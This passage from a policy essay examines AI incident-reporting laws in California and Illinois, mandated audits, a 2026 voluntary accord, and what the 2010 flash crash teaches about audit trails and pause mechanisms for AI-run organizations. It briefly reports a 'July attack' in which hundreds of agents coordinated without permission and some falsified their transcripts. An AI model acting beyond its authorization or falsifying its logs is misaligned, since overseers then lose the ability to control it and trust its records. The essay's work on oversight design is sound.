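Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those the public submits through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office is years late on more than 100 reports that the law requires it to write after fires and other disasters, according to LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*. This backlog is discouraging, but it does not prove that incident reports will go unread, because writing a disaster report is a different task from reading a one-page notice.

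California and Illinois also exempt the reports from their public-records laws. This protects trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from finding what officials miss. An outside analyst using CME data found the pattern that led to Sarao. Researchers will get only anonymized, combined annual figures on AI incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois.

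The three states will receive reports separately. California and Illinois may pass theirs to the federal government or other agencies but don't have to. If an AI agent disrupted a securities market, its developer could report to three states without any of them telling the SEC. The laws have a larger gap for AI-run organizations, because a company that uses agents built on another company's model is not a frontier developer and so has no duty to report what those agents do.

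### Outside auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to view them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

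Such an auditor would have a legal right to the materials, unlike the outside investigators of the July attack, who depended on OpenAI's invitation. But the auditor would mainly check whether the developer had written the required safety framework and followed it, so a developer could pass with a weak framework. No one is required to order a special audit after an incident. Even when the state asks for access to the report, it gets a redacted version. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

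The quality of the auditors matters as much as their independence. Chan and colleagues pointed to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One researcher found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate. Like TRUSTe, AI auditors may have an incentive to please their customers. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to be qualified at first. If a developer can choose among only two or three auditors, each will probably charge a high price, and the state will find it hard to reject a poor one.

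Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the administration of the law. Much like the brokers who pay for the audit trail, the developers will have no vote on the budget. But an annual audit should be easier to budget for, because an auditor can examine a sample, while the audit trail has to store every record.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

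Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The stock exchanges also police themselves, but even under the SEC's supervision they took years to agree on an audit trail. AI companies under a voluntary accord have less reason to agree on anything that costs them money, although they may move faster if they expect delay to bring stricter laws.

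### The argument from the flash crash

AI safety researchers often cite the 2010 crash as a warning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) used it as an example, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapted that example as a case study. According to the case study, trading algorithms made the crash worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit such imbalances and might even set off instability deliberately.

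That is a claim about danger, and it does not by itself show that governments need an audit trail for AI-run organizations. The full argument has four premises:

1. Automated systems that react to one another can cause harm before people understand what is happening.
2. Agents that run organizations will react to one another in this way, in many activities besides trading.
3. Without records designed in advance, authorities will be slow to explain the harm and to find out who is answerable for it.
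4. Such records take years to build, so governments have to start before the harm occurs.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems can outpace people. In the last seconds before CME's pause, high-frequency firms traded mostly with one another, although their programs were behaving much as they had on earlier days. The best reason to link agents' records is that organizations run by agents could fail in a similar way. Each agent's log may look normal, and investigators would then see the problem only by combining the logs.

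The evidence that agents in ordinary organizations will behave like this is much weaker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* makes a prediction about more flexible agents but doesn't test it with an experiment. The July attack showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate without permission, but they all worked inside one company's tests, and the attack took days. People had several warnings and time to stop the agents, so a better response to the alerts would have helped more than faster reconstruction. Many organizational decisions also take effect slowly. A company's agents may agree to a contract in a second, but the supplier still needs weeks to deliver.

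The market's history only partly supports the claim that better records produce faster explanations. Mismatched records slowed the SEC's staff in 2010, but CME's complete record did not settle the dispute over the cause or lead investigators straight to Sarao. Good records help investigators find out who did what, but they are much less useful for working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

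The history best supports the premise about timing. Even without the missed deadlines after 2016, the audit trail would have arrived more than nine years after the crash. AI systems will change far more in nine years than stock orders did, so an early start is more urgent, but a detailed design is also more likely to be out of date before anyone finishes it.

### Where markets and organizations differ

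The audit trail could work because only a few things can happen to a stock order, and even then the instructions for brokers run to hundreds of pages. An AI-run organization might sign contracts, write code, hire people, answer customers and move money. Chan and colleagues left open which of an agent's actions to link to an identity. They thought linking each mouse click was probably not feasible and suggested linking groups of actions instead. But two companies could group the actions in the same purchase differently, and then nobody could match their records automatically.

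Stock orders also pass through licensed brokers and a limited number of exchanges, which regulators can fine or shut down. But anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did to investigate the July attack. A reporting duty that applies only to large developers would miss agents run this way.

These objections are strong against a single record of everything agents do, but weaker against records kept at particular points. An AI-run organization still needs a bank to pay suppliers and a telephone company to call customers. Both are licensed, already keep records of payments and calls, and could add an agent's ID to those records. Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials in similar settings, such as large financial transactions and contact with people. The market precedent applies most directly in these settings, because the actions have standard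 forms and someone other than the agent's owner holds the record.

AI developers may also hold fuller logs than brokers did. A broker's records might show that a firm canceled its bids but not why, while an agent's transcript may include its reasoning. It may make more sense to require developers to preserve their logs and hand them over in a common format than to copy everything into a central database. This duty would need strong enforcement, though. California has accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, and some of the July agents had falsified their transcripts. If an organization runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer may have no logs to hand over.

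Chan and colleagues used an agent-run company as an example and suggested that at least one person should be able to answer for each agent. CME's system already worked this way for traders, and the code on Sarao's orders let the CFTC connect them to him. But someone responsible for 1,000 agents may know almost nothing about what any of them did. A regulator given that person's name would know whom to question, but not whether that person was at fault.

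The crash also reversed within minutes, and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades afterwards. Chan and colleagues proposed similar rollbacks for agents, which could, for instance, undo a mistaken change to employees' pay. But nobody can take back confidential data once others have copied it, or undo an injury. Fast attribution is valuable in such cases if the agents are still active, because investigators have to find whoever can shut them down. Explaining the full sequence of events can wait until the harm has stopped.

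For irreversible harm, CME's five-second pause is a better model than the audit trail. Chan and colleagues suggested agent channels, which are separate connections that a service would provide for AI agents. If a harmful instruction began spreading between agents, the service could close that channel while people kept using the ordinary one. The service would not need to know which agent was responsible, just as CME did not need to know who was selling. The measure would fail against agents that posed as people, so services would still need a way to recognize agents.
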